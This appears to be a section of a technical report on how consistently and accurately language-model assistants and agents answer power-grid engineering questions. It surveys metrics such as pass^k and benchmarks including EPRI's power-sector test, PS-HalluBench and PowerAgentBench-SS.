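Results from Bjarnason and colleagues show how hard it is to predict the effect of such a change. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with additional training, which might resemble a vendor's update. On the scaffold that its developers used in training, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% and Qwen3-32B scored 23.9%, each at its recommended temperature. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview scored lower than Qwen3-32B, at 19.2% compared with 22.3%. A vendor could therefore truthfully report an improvement that a utility using different settings would not see.

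A utility that runs a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers can rule out silent changes to the model, but it would still have to control the prompt, the documents and the tools. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals even when the agent stays the same, because databases, data formats and documents change around it.

### Hard questions and easy ones

An assistant could write a competent plan for an N-2 study but misstate the winter rating of the line it concerns, because study plans follow a common pattern and the rating is a rare fact. It is therefore unsafe to assume, as people usually do with engineers, that a language model that can plan the study can also read a line rating from a table.

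Every model in the Princeton study became less accurate as tasks got harder across GAIA's three levels. But difficulty is a weak guide to whether any single answer is right, and the agents' own confidence often doesn't help. The most accurate agent on the tracker was right on 80% of tasks, but its confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance). The highest AUROC among the 15 agents was 0.75.

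Models also differ in which types of task they handle reliably. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analysis, found GLM-5.3-Flash unreliable on one type and steadier on another, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. A utility therefore needs to test models on routine lookups as well as difficult studies.

### How to measure consistency

The simplest measure of consistency is how often pairs of answers agree. Suppose a tester asks an assistant ten times whether line B will overload, and it answers yes eight times and no twice. Of the 45 pairs of answers, 29 agree, or 64%. The tester should compare conclusions rather than exact wording, since "Queens, New York" and "New York City" don't contradict each other.

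If the tester knows the right answer, variance is another option. When a share p of the attempts succeeds, the variance is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues convert this into a score from 0 to 1:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent.

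A third measure, pass^k, counts only success. *τ-bench* introduced it as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Programmers more often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which makes sense when they can test each attempt and keep the one that works. An operator usually gets one answer and needs it to be right. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

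pass^k = (number of ways to choose k of the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the n attempts)

With nine successes in ten attempts, pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial equipment maintenance, adopted the measure because industry requires consistent behaviour and retries are impractical. But by default it reports pass^1, the ordinary success rate.

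Two assistants can both average 90% accuracy but differ in how consistently they answer the same question. If the first has a 90% chance of being right on every question and its attempts are independent, its chance of answering a question correctly eight times in a row (its pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The second is always right on 90 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other ten, so its pass^8 is 90%. Engineers could find those ten questions and avoid using the second assistant for them, whereas the first assistant's errors could occur on any question.

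Real systems fall between these extremes, so raising the average success rate to the power k can greatly underestimate the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% of single attempts on one scaffold. If its chance of success were the same on every task, its pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed, would be 0.5%, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 15.5%.

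Attempts at the same question may not be independent. They may share an out-of-date document, or an earlier attempt may have changed a record that a later one reads. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states that pass^k predicts the results of new attempts only if they are independent and the task and configuration stay fixed. A vendor's update changes the configuration, so the earlier pass^k no longer meets that condition.

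More recent models differ greatly on this measure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked the resulting database records.

| Model | Success on a single attempt | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
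| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks, but on about 78% of all tasks it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Claude Opus 5's success rate on single attempts was only 15 points higher, but it solved more than four times as many tasks on every attempt. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies could also vary. Many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the records, and nothing in the response showed that they had failed.

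### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

The Princeton study is the broadest attempt to answer this. It measures three properties separately from average accuracy: consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs), robustness (whether it copes with rewording and faults) and predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results). The overall reliability score is the mean of the three. The study scores safety separately, based on how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm results, so that a good average doesn't hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a later review, adds that if a system acts on the outside world or keeps a memory, tests should also cover how well it recovers from errors and how well people can govern it.

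The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, at temperature 0 where possible. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over the 24 months, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Calibration clearly improved, but consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

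An agent can be consistent without being accurate. The least accurate agent was right on only 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, because it usually failed the same tasks each time.

The gap between accuracy and reliability partly reflects the scale, because robustness makes up a third of the overall score and was already between 0.84 and 0.99, leaving it little room to rise. The τ-bench results rest on only 26 of the original 50 tasks, because outside researchers had found errors in the other 24. The researchers corrected their consistency formula after readers pointed out that it gave zero to every task with mixed results. The corrected scores for outcome consistency range from 0.55 to 0.87.

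In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't expect agents to reach full reliability in about three years. They concede that a straight-line projection would give that result, but they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The study doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5, whose results in the office tasks suggest that some current models are much more consistent than others of similar accuracy.

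### What an operator gains from repeatable answers

In the trade-press column *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, Knuckey (2026) lists repeatability first among four requirements for reliable AI, citing an executive whose company sells such systems. The other three are structured knowledge, the ability to say "I don't know" and traceable reasoning.

A repeatable answer can still be wrong. If the most probable word is "within" when line B is overloaded, always choosing that word turns an error in six runs out of ten into an error in every run. *DMAIC-Bench* found a similar pattern on one type of task, where 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right and the same failures kept recurring. An operator who repeats the question as a check would then seem to confirm the wrong answer. Answers are also repeatable only when the input is identical, so a colleague who words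 the question differently may still get another answer.

Repeatable answers let operators investigate errors. After an incident, an engineer can replay the case, check that the assistant gives the same advice, and then change one input at a time. If restoring a missing measurement corrects the advice, the missing data probably caused the error. A stored transcript shows what the assistant wrote, but an auditor can't use it to run this kind of experiment. Replay requires a fuller record than reconstructing a decision does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists prompts, tools and memory among the items to record for each trial, and a grid operator would also have to record the network data as they stood at the time.

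Repeatable output also simplifies regression tests, in which engineers ask a product a fixed set of questions before and after an update. If the output is repeatable and the inputs are the same, any changed answer must come from the update. If the output varies, engineers have to run each question several times and allow for chance. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a difference of two or three points between single runs may be noise.

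*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a paired test for such comparisons. The test counts a task as solved only if every run succeeds, then compares how many tasks changed status in each direction. Suppose a utility has 200 test questions. After an update, 15 that the assistant used to get right every time no longer pass, while five others now do. If the update made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The utility would have good reason to hold back the update and examine the 15 questions, starting with any that concern operating limits.

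## How often are models wrong on power-system questions?

Leading models of 2025, working without engineering software, wrongly answered about one in seven multiple-choice questions about the power sector and between a third and a half of the open-ended ones. In a 2026 test, the best model failed 15 times out of 40 on questions that required calculating a network's condition and checking it against operating limits. Each figure depends on who chose the questions, how the models had to answer and which models took part, and none is an error rate for a control-room product.

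### EPRI's test of power-sector knowledge

EPRI, the research body behind aLLarMa and Raphson, ran the largest of these tests and announced it in December 2025 (EPRI, 2025). For the test, 94 experts wrote more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics, using public sources that include EPRI's own reports. The models first answered multiple-choice questions from memory, then again with web search, and finally gave short answers to open-ended questions. EPRI ran each model three times in each phase.

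EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a set of slides from three weeks before the announcement, gives the median score across the three runs for each of four models.

| Model | Multiple choice, from memory | Multiple choice, with web search | Open-ended, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
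| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |

In these scores, a medium question counts twice and a hard one three times. A model that gets nine of ten easy questions right, eight of ten medium ones and five of ten hard ones has a plain score of 73% but a weighted score of 67%. The announcement quotes 83–86% for leading models on multiple choice, which matches the top five models in another chart on the slides. It also reports an average fall of 27 points on open-ended questions, consistent with the table's average of 26.5. Grok 4 had the highest score from memory and the lowest on open-ended questions, so a multiple-choice ranking would have been a poor guide to which model to buy.

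EPRI reports that the top models scored 46–71% on expert-level questions. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports 63% for GPT-5 on the hardest open-ended questions and 46–59% for the other four models. EPRI ran the open-ended questions both with and without web search, which may explain why the top scores differ. In both accounts, the best model got more than a quarter of these questions wrong.

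Web search made little difference. The gain was 2–4% according to the announcement and zero to four points according to the slides, and EPRI warns that a search can bring in irrelevant or misleading pages. Searching would probably help even less with line ratings and switching procedures, which utilities rarely publish. The experts' use of public sources may also have helped the models, since some of that material was probably in the models' training text.

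Averages by topic can hide weak spots. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025), a presentation for EPRI, gives preliminary results in which the average score across models was between 75% and 90% on every topic shown. But on outage coordination, which AI Genie supports at CAISO, the models averaged 96% on easy questions and 52% on hard ones. On voltage management, they averaged 96% and 66%. The order was reversed for emergency operations, with 48% on easy questions and 82% on hard ones. Either the emergency set contained very few easy questions, or the experts' view of difficulty did not match which questions were hard for the models.

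Open-weight models, which a utility can run on its own computers, scored only a little lower on multiple-choice questions. EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025) reports that the best of them scored about 81%.

EPRI has since turned the benchmark into a website, *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, and adds new models as it tests them. The site's written summary gives no numbers but repeats the main findings that models do worse on expert-level and open-ended questions and that web search helps only slightly. An interactive chart breaks scores down by difficulty and topic. A utility choosing a model now should start with this site, because the 2025 figures are for models that developers have since replaced.

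### Why the question format changes the score

A model can pick the right option without being able to produce the answer. The simplest way is a lucky guess. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and chooses at random among m options for the rest, then

expected score = k + (1 − k)/m

On four-option questions, a model that knows 84% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would score 88% on average. Blind guessing would therefore explain about four points of the fall, which exceeded 20 points for every model in EPRI's table.

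The options also give information. For the three-line network described earlier, a question might ask how much line B carries after the loss of line A, with the options 100, 150, 200 and 300 MW. A model that has worked out only that B must carry more than its original 120 MW, and that line C must still carry something, can rule out 100 and 300. It then has an even chance of picking the correct answer, 200. Without the options, it would have to calculate 200 itself. Options also show the expected unit and precision, and a calculation that matches none of them shows that something went wrong.

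GPT-5's scores give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If the questions were the same in both formats, and GPT-5 picked the right option for every question it could answer without options, then it also picked the right option for about 64% of the questions it could not answer without them (21 points out of 33). Random guessing would get 25% of these right.

Some of the fall may come from the test instead. EPRI (2026) rewrote only a subset of the questions as open-ended, and that subset may have been harder than the rest. Free-text answers are also harder to grade. According to EPRI Journal, EPRI grades them automatically with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute, and can add expert review for higher-stakes questions. The stricter the grader, the larger the fall would look. Even so, the open-ended score is closer to what an operator would experience,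 because operators don't give the assistant four answers to choose from.

The content of the questions affects scores as much as their format does. *VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) poses 150 four-option questions about an eight-bus distribution feeder, a local network that delivers power to customers, with solar panels, batteries and car chargers. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, received a description of the feeder but no software, and scored between 41.3% and 49.3%. By the formula above, getting only 22–32% of the answers without guessing, and guessing the rest, would produce the same scores.

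Every model did worse on the "easy" questions (36–48%) than on the "medium" ones (54–68%). An easy question might ask which bus has the lowest voltage. An engineer with the solved power flow on screen can read that off, but a model without the solution has nothing to look up. Some medium questions need only the supplied data and a short formula, such as √(r² + x²) for the impedance of a line with resistance r and reactance x. On the hard questions, Opus 4.8 got 14 of 50 right (28%), barely better than chance. The instructions also required a single-letter answer, so no model could reply that it needed to run a power flow first.

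### Five kinds of question in PS-HalluBench

*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tests language models for the mistakes that worry grid engineers. The University of Arkansas team wrote 200 questions by hand, 40 in each of five categories, and put them to ten models that had no access to search, code or calculation software. Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had produced them. They agreed on 97.85% of the grades and settled the other 43 by discussion.

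One numerical question describes a ten-bus network and asks for the best place to connect a small generator. A sound method is to run a power flow for each candidate bus and compare the results, but a model without software has to attempt this in text. Only the exact bus counts as correct. When the answer is an electrical quantity, the graders allowed an error of 2%, so they would accept 197 MW if the correct answer were 200 MW.

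The topology questions are about how the parts of a network connect. In one, the model must read a list of the branches in a seven-bus network and name the buses connected directly to bus 4. This requires checking the whole list but no calculation. If the branches were 1–2, 2–4, 3–4, 4–6 and 5–7, the correct answer would be buses 2, 3 and 6, and an answer that left one out would be wrong.

In the operating-limit category, a model might receive the branches, loads, generators and voltage limits of a six-bus network and have to name every bus whose voltage is out of range. The voltages are not given, so the model must calculate them before comparing each one with its limits. Some questions cover the network after it has lost an element, which makes them small contingency analyses.

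In the false-premise example, line 7–10 of a ten-bus network is out of service, and an unreliable report suggests that bus 7 is cut off. The question is how much temporary generation bus 7 needs. The model should trace the remaining lines before calculating anything, because bus 7 is not cut off if another line still reaches it. Eight of the 40 questions in this category have valid premises, so a model that rejects every premise would get those eight wrong.

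The last category tests abstention. In one question, a line without losses joins two buses with voltages of 1.00 and 1.01 per unit (multiples of the normal voltage), and the model has to say which way active power flows. It is tempting to answer that power flows from the higher voltage to the lower, as current does in a battery circuit. In an alternating-current network, however,

P = (V₁V₂/X) × sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

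where P is the active power flowing from bus 1 to bus 2, V₁ and V₂ are the voltages, X is the line's reactance, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles. The direction depends on the angles, which the question doesn't give. The correct response is that the information is insufficient.

| Category | All ten models | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 31% | 52.5% | 60% |
| Topology | 30% | 52.5% | 70% |
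| Operating limits | 21.75% | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| False premises | 55.25% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Abstention | 58.75% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Overall | 39.35% | 61% | 73.5% |

Operating limits, the category closest to a control-room decision, had the lowest average score. An error in the calculation can make the limit check wrong, and the final list of violations has to be complete. A missed violation is a false-safe conclusion, but the graders also failed answers that reported a nonexistent violation or named the wrong component, so GPT-5.4's 15 failures in 40 are not a false-safe rate. A utility running its own test should count missed violations and false alarms separately, because a missed violation can leave the network exposed, while a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time.

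The topology scores mostly reflect memory, because 30 of the 40 questions depend on knowing standard IEEE test systems, the networks researchers use as common examples. GPT-5.4 got 19 of those 30 right, and nine of the ten that supplied the network's connections. When Chowdhury and colleagues gave it verified network data, its total rose from 28 to 39. A model can't remember a utility's confidential network, so an assistant without current network data could do worse than these scores suggest.

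The abstention category contains 21 unanswerable questions and 19 answerable ones. Across the ten models, 78% of responses to the answerable questions were correct, compared with only 41% for the unanswerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on more general questions. An operator working with missing measurements during a disturbance could easily ask an unanswerable question without realising it.

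### What the averages hide

The 39.35% average combines very different models. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B averaged 63%, while the other seven, GPT-4o from 2024 and six small open models, averaged 29%. A utility that buys access to a leading model can largely disregard those seven scores. They matter more to a utility that has to run a small model on its own server, though Qwen3.5-27B is also an open model and scored 55%. Size did not reliably predict scores. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 35.5%, while Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 21.5%.

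The 41% for unanswerable questions also understates how well the best model did. GPT-5.4 made five errors in the whole abstention category, so it handled at least 16 of the 21 unanswerable questions (76%) correctly.

Category scores also depend on the mix of questions. A model that declined every abstention question would be useless, yet it would score 52.5%, not far below the ten-model average of 58.75%. In the false-premise category, 32 of the 40 premises are invalid, so a habit of objecting would also help, although the model would still need to reach the right engineering conclusion. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore also calculated averages that give equal weight to the two types of question within each category. The results, 59.66% for abstention and 56.09% for false premises, were close to the original scores.

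The team gave the models no instruction to abstain or to question a premise, because it wanted to find out whether they would do so unprompted. A vendor's system prompt could change the result in either direction.

Each model answered each question only once, most of them at a temperature of 0.7, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much a model's answers vary between runs. EPRI ran each model three times, which is better, but a median score doesn't show whether the model failed the same questions each time.

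The Arkansas team also made the questions hard on purpose, to leave room for future models to improve. Routine work would include many easier questions, so the 39% score does not predict how often a model would be right in practice. With only 40 questions per category, small differences between models may be due to chance.

The test left out the strongest models of late 2026. It included no Claude or Gemini model, and GPT-5.4 was the newest from OpenAI. On operating limits, GPT-5.1 scored 32.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 62.5%, which suggests that newer models could do considerably better. GPT-5.4 typically spent more than three minutes on each of these questions, probably working through the calculation in text, whereas a power-flow program would solve a six-bus network in well under a second. Newer models did not always do better on the VeraGrid questions, where Grok 4.5 scored 44.7% without tools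 and Grok 4.3 scored 46%. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but as agents with tools for retrieving data, and the best scored 74.2%.

### Errors in reading diagrams and grid files

Operators and engineers often want an assistant to read a document they already have. McGuinness, of EPRI's European arm, described a trial of this in 2024 with four commercial chatbots, which he didn't name because they were changing so fast. He gave them substation diagrams, grid model files and rules for setting protection relays, the devices that detect a fault and disconnect the faulty line.

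The chatbots were weakest on diagrams. None could consistently identify how a substation's busbars (the conductors that join its circuits) were arranged. One returned a valid identifier for the wrong line, and gave details of 110-kilovolt equipment when McGuinness asked about a 400-kilovolt line. None made up a value in this test, but some real values were attached to the wrong equipment. This is dangerous because an operator who searched the diagram for such a value would find it and could take the answer to be correct.

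The chatbots did much better with text. Three of the four correctly traced a path through a grid model file and added up the impedances of its sections, and the results were similar on a larger model with 570 buses. When McGuinness first ran the test in mid-2024, only one chatbot could analyse the model. By the end of the year, two more could. These results are too old to describe current products, but they show that a chatbot's accuracy on text files is a poor guide to its accuracy on diagrams.

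One reported failure shows how a tester can also be wrong. A relay measures a line through transformers that scale down its voltage and current. McGuinness marked a chatbot wrong for converting the line's impedance to the relay's scale by multiplying it by the current ratio and dividing by the voltage ratio. But impedance is voltage divided by current, so

relay impedance = (V/voltage ratio) ÷ (I/current ratio) = line impedance × current ratio/voltage ratio

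The chatbot was right if the ratios have their usual meaning, the line value divided by the relay value. It then adopted the tester's version for the rest of the conversation. To guard against this kind of error by testers, Chowdhury and colleagues had two people prepare the reference answers independently and checked the calculations with conventional solvers.

### ElecBench and fine-tuned models

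An earlier benchmark, *ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), was the first to focus on power dispatch, the work of directing generators and power flows. Its 2025 version (Zhou and colleagues) has 1,371 questions on general knowledge, dispatch, monitoring, and black start, which means restoring a network after a complete blackout. It scores models on six qualities, including factual accuracy, logic, stability and fairness. GPT-4 came first among eight models, ahead of Meta's Llama 2 and GAIA, a model specialised for dispatch. The models did well on fairness and security but had clear gaps in factual accuracy and logic.

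All three named models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the test's design is still instructive. GPT-4 scored highest, but it had helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their own questions by hand to avoid this kind of bias.

GAIA came second to a general model, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning, or training a model further on specialist material, makes it more accurate on grid questions. In *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*, Slavchev, Keller and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model at Texas A&M University, using a method many utilities could afford. They had GPT-4o turn pages of a power-systems textbook into questions and answers, trained the model on 90% of them and tested it on the other 10%.

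The paper's two metrics don't measure how many answers were correct. BERTScore compares the meaning of an answer's words with those of a reference answer, and the model scored 0.77. An answer that gives "line B carries 200 MW, which is above its limit" instead of "line B carries 150 MW, which is within its limit" could still score well because the two sentences are very similar. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token of the reference answer. The model's perplexity of about 7 means that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The paper doesn't give either score for the model before fine-tuning, so the scores can't show whether fine-tuning helped.

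Slavchev and colleagues also had both versions interpret the output of a contingency-analysis script. They judged the original model's summary factually correct but mechanical, and preferred the fine-tuned model's summary because it connected the results better and sounded more professional. Sounding more professional does not show that a model is more accurate, so a vendor that advertises a model trained on power-system text should report the share of correct answers before and after training, on questions that did not come from the same textbook.

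## How much do simulators, documents and automatic checks help?

Connecting a language model to a simulator or to verified network data prevents many calculation and memory errors, but the model can still choose the wrong thing to calculate. In one pair of experiments, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70% to 97.5% on questions about network layout and from 20% to 70% on generator placement. In another test, the newer GPT-5.5, even with a working power-flow tool, found fewer of the worst outages than a simple ranking by line loading did.

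### The model proposes and other software calculates

In many grid agents, a conventional solver computes every number, and the language model only chooses the studies and explains the results. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, make this a design rule for Grid Agents, their company's product for assessing new connections to the grid, and leave the decisions to engineers.

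Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, apply the design to emergency line shutoffs. In extreme weather, utilities sometimes switch off lines to avoid starting wildfires. The remaining lines may then overload, and opening (switching off) a few more can steer power away from the overloaded ones. The model receives a summary of the shutoff and writes a plan in a fixed format, such as "open (S6:135)" for line 135 in corridor 6. A program rejects any plan that it can't read, that opens a line already out of service, or that opens more than three lines. A power flow calculation then tests the remaining plans. The system can generate several plans and keep the best one that passes, or do nothing if none does.

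On a 118-bus test network, the power flow calculation found no solution for half of the plans from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. After Chehade and Zhu fine-tuned the model on an optimisation program's answers, the failure rate fell below 10%. An ordinary neural network with one hidden layer, trained on the same answers, failed least often, though some of its plans were costly. A language model may not be the best source of proposals for a task whose output is a short list of switches.

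Checks of this kind work well on whatever the model proposes, but they can't show that the model studied the right case or that its list is complete. In the three-line network described earlier, a power flow for the loss of line C gives 150 MW on each remaining line, which is correct and within limits. An assistant that ran only this case and reported that the network can survive the loss of any line would be wrong, because losing A or B causes an overload.

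### Solver feedback and verified network data

Chowdhury and colleagues followed up their benchmark with two experiments on GPT-5.4, its highest scorer. In one, the model had to choose where to place one to three small generators on a local network of 10 to 69 buses, with up to 2,278 possible combinations. The best placement had the lowest combined score for power losses and voltage deviations. The model proposed a placement, a solver returned the score and any limits the placement broke, and the model could then revise. Every method that used the solver could run it at most ten times.

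| Method | Best placement found | Average gap to the best score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 9.4% | 147 s |
| GPT-5.4, one round of ten solver runs | 42.5% | 11.0% | 79 s |
| GPT-5.4, two rounds of five | 55% | 3.8% | 177 s |
| GPT-5.4, five rounds of two | 70% | 2.9% | 445 s |
| Random choice with solver | 23% | 8.9% | 0.03 s |
| Heuristic with solver | 55% | 21.8% | 0.02 s |
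| Greedy search with solver | 35% | 3.3% | 0.02 s |

Going from one round to five raised the score from 42.5% to 70% with the same number of solver runs, so the gain came from using earlier results to choose the next proposals. The heuristic, which ranks buses by how much demand lies beyond them and how far they are from the substation, found the best placement as often as GPT-5.4 did in two rounds, but its other placements tended to be much worse than the best. Greedy search, which builds on the best result so far, rarely found the best placement but usually came close.

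None of these methods was necessary on networks this small, because Chowdhury and colleagues could try every combination to get their reference answers. At the speed of the heuristic's solver runs, trying all 2,278 combinations would take about six seconds, or somewhat longer on the largest networks, while GPT-5.4's five rounds took more than seven minutes. An assistant would do better to start the full search than to guess at placements. Guided search becomes worthwhile when there are too many combinations to try.

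In the other experiment, the topology test mentioned earlier, giving GPT-5.4 verified connection data corrected 11 of its 12 errors and introduced no new ones. Its median response time fell from 10.4 to 2.5 seconds. If the data had made no difference, 11 changes would all go in the same direction about once in 1,000 trials. However, the researchers supplied the right data directly. In a control room, the assistant would first have to find the current network model, and a model that omitted yesterday's switching could give it the wrong connections.

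### A search for dangerous double outages

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave agents too many cases to check individually. Its 39-bus network has 46 branches that can fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could calculate the result for only 80 pairs and then had to submit the 20 most severe. The researchers measured severity by how far lines exceeded their emergency limits, with a penalty if the network split apart. They repeated the test at eight operating points with different demand and generation.

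The agents had two tools for deciding which pairs to check. One ranks pairs by how heavily loaded the lines were before they failed, and the other estimates where their power would go. In the three-line network, for example, losing line A moves two-thirds of its 120 MW to line B and one-third to line C. The table compares the language models with simple programs that had the same limit of 80 checks.

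| Method | Share of the worst 20 found and submitted | Worst severity found, relative to the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by loading | 52% ± 2 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% ± 21 | 96% |
| Ranking by estimated power shift | 8% ± 2 | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% ± 2 | 90% |
| Random choice | 8% ± 6 | 93% |
| Command-R | 2% ± 5 | 96% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% ± 3 | 83% |

GPT-5.5 could have matched the best result by checking the first 80 pairs in the loading ranking, although an engineer wouldn't necessarily know in advance which ranking would work better on a given network. GPT-5.5's actual results varied widely, from about two to ten of the worst 20 within one standard deviation of the mean. The 96% in the last column is only three percentage points higher than the 93% achieved by random choice.

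The smaller models failed in different ways. Qwen3.5's results matched the power-shift ranking's exactly, which suggests that it checked the pairs at the top of that list. Mistral Nemo used only 28 of its 80 checks on average and repeated some requests. Command-R found 13% of the worst 20 but submitted a final list at only one of the eight operating points. None of the language models tried to correct the overloads by redispatch, although they had a tool for it.

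This simplified test leaves out voltage limits, and an ordinary program could calculate all 1,035 cases. The limit of 80 checks represents the difficulty of checking every pair on a larger network.

### How to measure false-safe conclusions

Mylonas and colleagues define the rate of false-safe conclusions as

false-safe rate = dangerous cases not both calculated and reported / all dangerous cases

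If an agent lists a dangerous pair but never runs the power flow for it, the pair still counts as missed, so a lucky guess earns no credit.

With this definition, even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of about 62% under the test's rules. Mylonas and colleagues class the worst 5% of pairs, or 52, as dangerous, but an agent can submit only 20, so it would leave out at least 32 of the 52. A reader who saw the rate without knowing the rules would think the agent was reckless.

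The paper does not report the measured rate, but the published scores set bounds on it. GPT-5.5 submitted six of the worst 20 on average. Anywhere from none to all of the rest of its list could have come from the other 32 dangerous pairs, so its average rate was between 62% and 88%. For the loading ranking, which found about ten of the worst 20, the range is 62% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the published scores do not show which method left out fewer dangerous pairs overall.

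A longer list would solve this problem, since 80 checks are enough to cover all 52 dangerous pairs. Defining danger by the operating limits would also help. A fixed 5% cutoff labels 52 cases as dangerous even on a very robust network, and on a weak one it leaves out every breach outside the worst 5%.

The rate also counts any pair the agent doesn't report as one it declared safe. Suppose one agent reports 20 dangerous pairs and says it did not check 955 others, while another reports the same 20 and declares the rest safe. Both get the same rate, but only the second has misled the operator. A utility should count dangerous cases declared safe separately from those the assistant listed as unchecked.

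### Why leading agents score 97% on another test

GPT-5.5 found less than a third of the worst cases in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, but it scored 0.97 out of 1 in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026). The second benchmark has 41 types of task, including short-circuit currents, relay settings, generator schedules and the restoration of supply after a fault. The agent reads a task file and writes its answer to another file. A program then recalculates the relevant quantities and checks them against the limits, ignoring the agent's explanation. An answer that breaks any limit scores 0. Other answers score up to 1, depending on how close they are to the best solution.

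OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, averaged 0.973 on the published tasks and 0.995 on new versions generated for the test. Cursor's agent with the Composer 2.5 model scored 0.973 and 1.000. The similar scores on published and new tasks suggest that the agents had not simply memorised the published ones. Four cheaper models, each run with two agent programs on the published tasks, did much worse.

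| Model | With OpenCode | With Aider |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The software around the model changed scores by up to 0.34. Every model did worse with Aider, possibly because it is designed for editing code. Most of its low scores came from wrong answers rather than badly formatted ones. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

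GPT-5.5 did so well here and so poorly on the double outages for several reasons. Trashchenkov's tasks involve a few buses or a short series of values, and the agent receives all the data. Codex can write and run its own programs, so it can calculate every case that matters. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, the model could issue only six fixed commands and had to choose which 8% of the cases to check. To learn how an assistant will perform on its own network, a utility therefore needs a test with a similar number of cases, the same tools and the same agent software.

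Trashchenkov notes that the tasks never require an agent to operate professional power-system software, and he doesn't claim that the leading agents have mastered grid engineering. He suggests using the benchmark to screen cheaper models before testing them on more realistic tasks.

### How agents exposed a faulty answer checker

An automatic check can give wrong results if the engineering in its code is wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, the agent has to find the damaged section of a power line from customer complaints and indicators that register a passing fault current. All three agents in the main test gave the same correct answer, but the checking program marked it wrong.

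Suppose a line runs from a substation past indicator 1 and then indicator 2, and the damage is between the two. Fault current flows from the substation to the damage, so it passes indicator 1 but doesn't reach indicator 2. The checker's code wrongly assumed that the indicator at the far end of the damaged section would also register the current. Given a signal from indicator 1 and none from indicator 2, the checker would have placed the damage between the substation and indicator 1, and a repair crew that relied on it would have gone to the wrong section.

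The benchmark's own tests had missed the mistake because the program that produced the reference answers used the same faulty function as the checker, so their results always matched. Trashchenkov has since compared three types of calculation with answers worked out by hand, but most of the 41 types have no such independent check.

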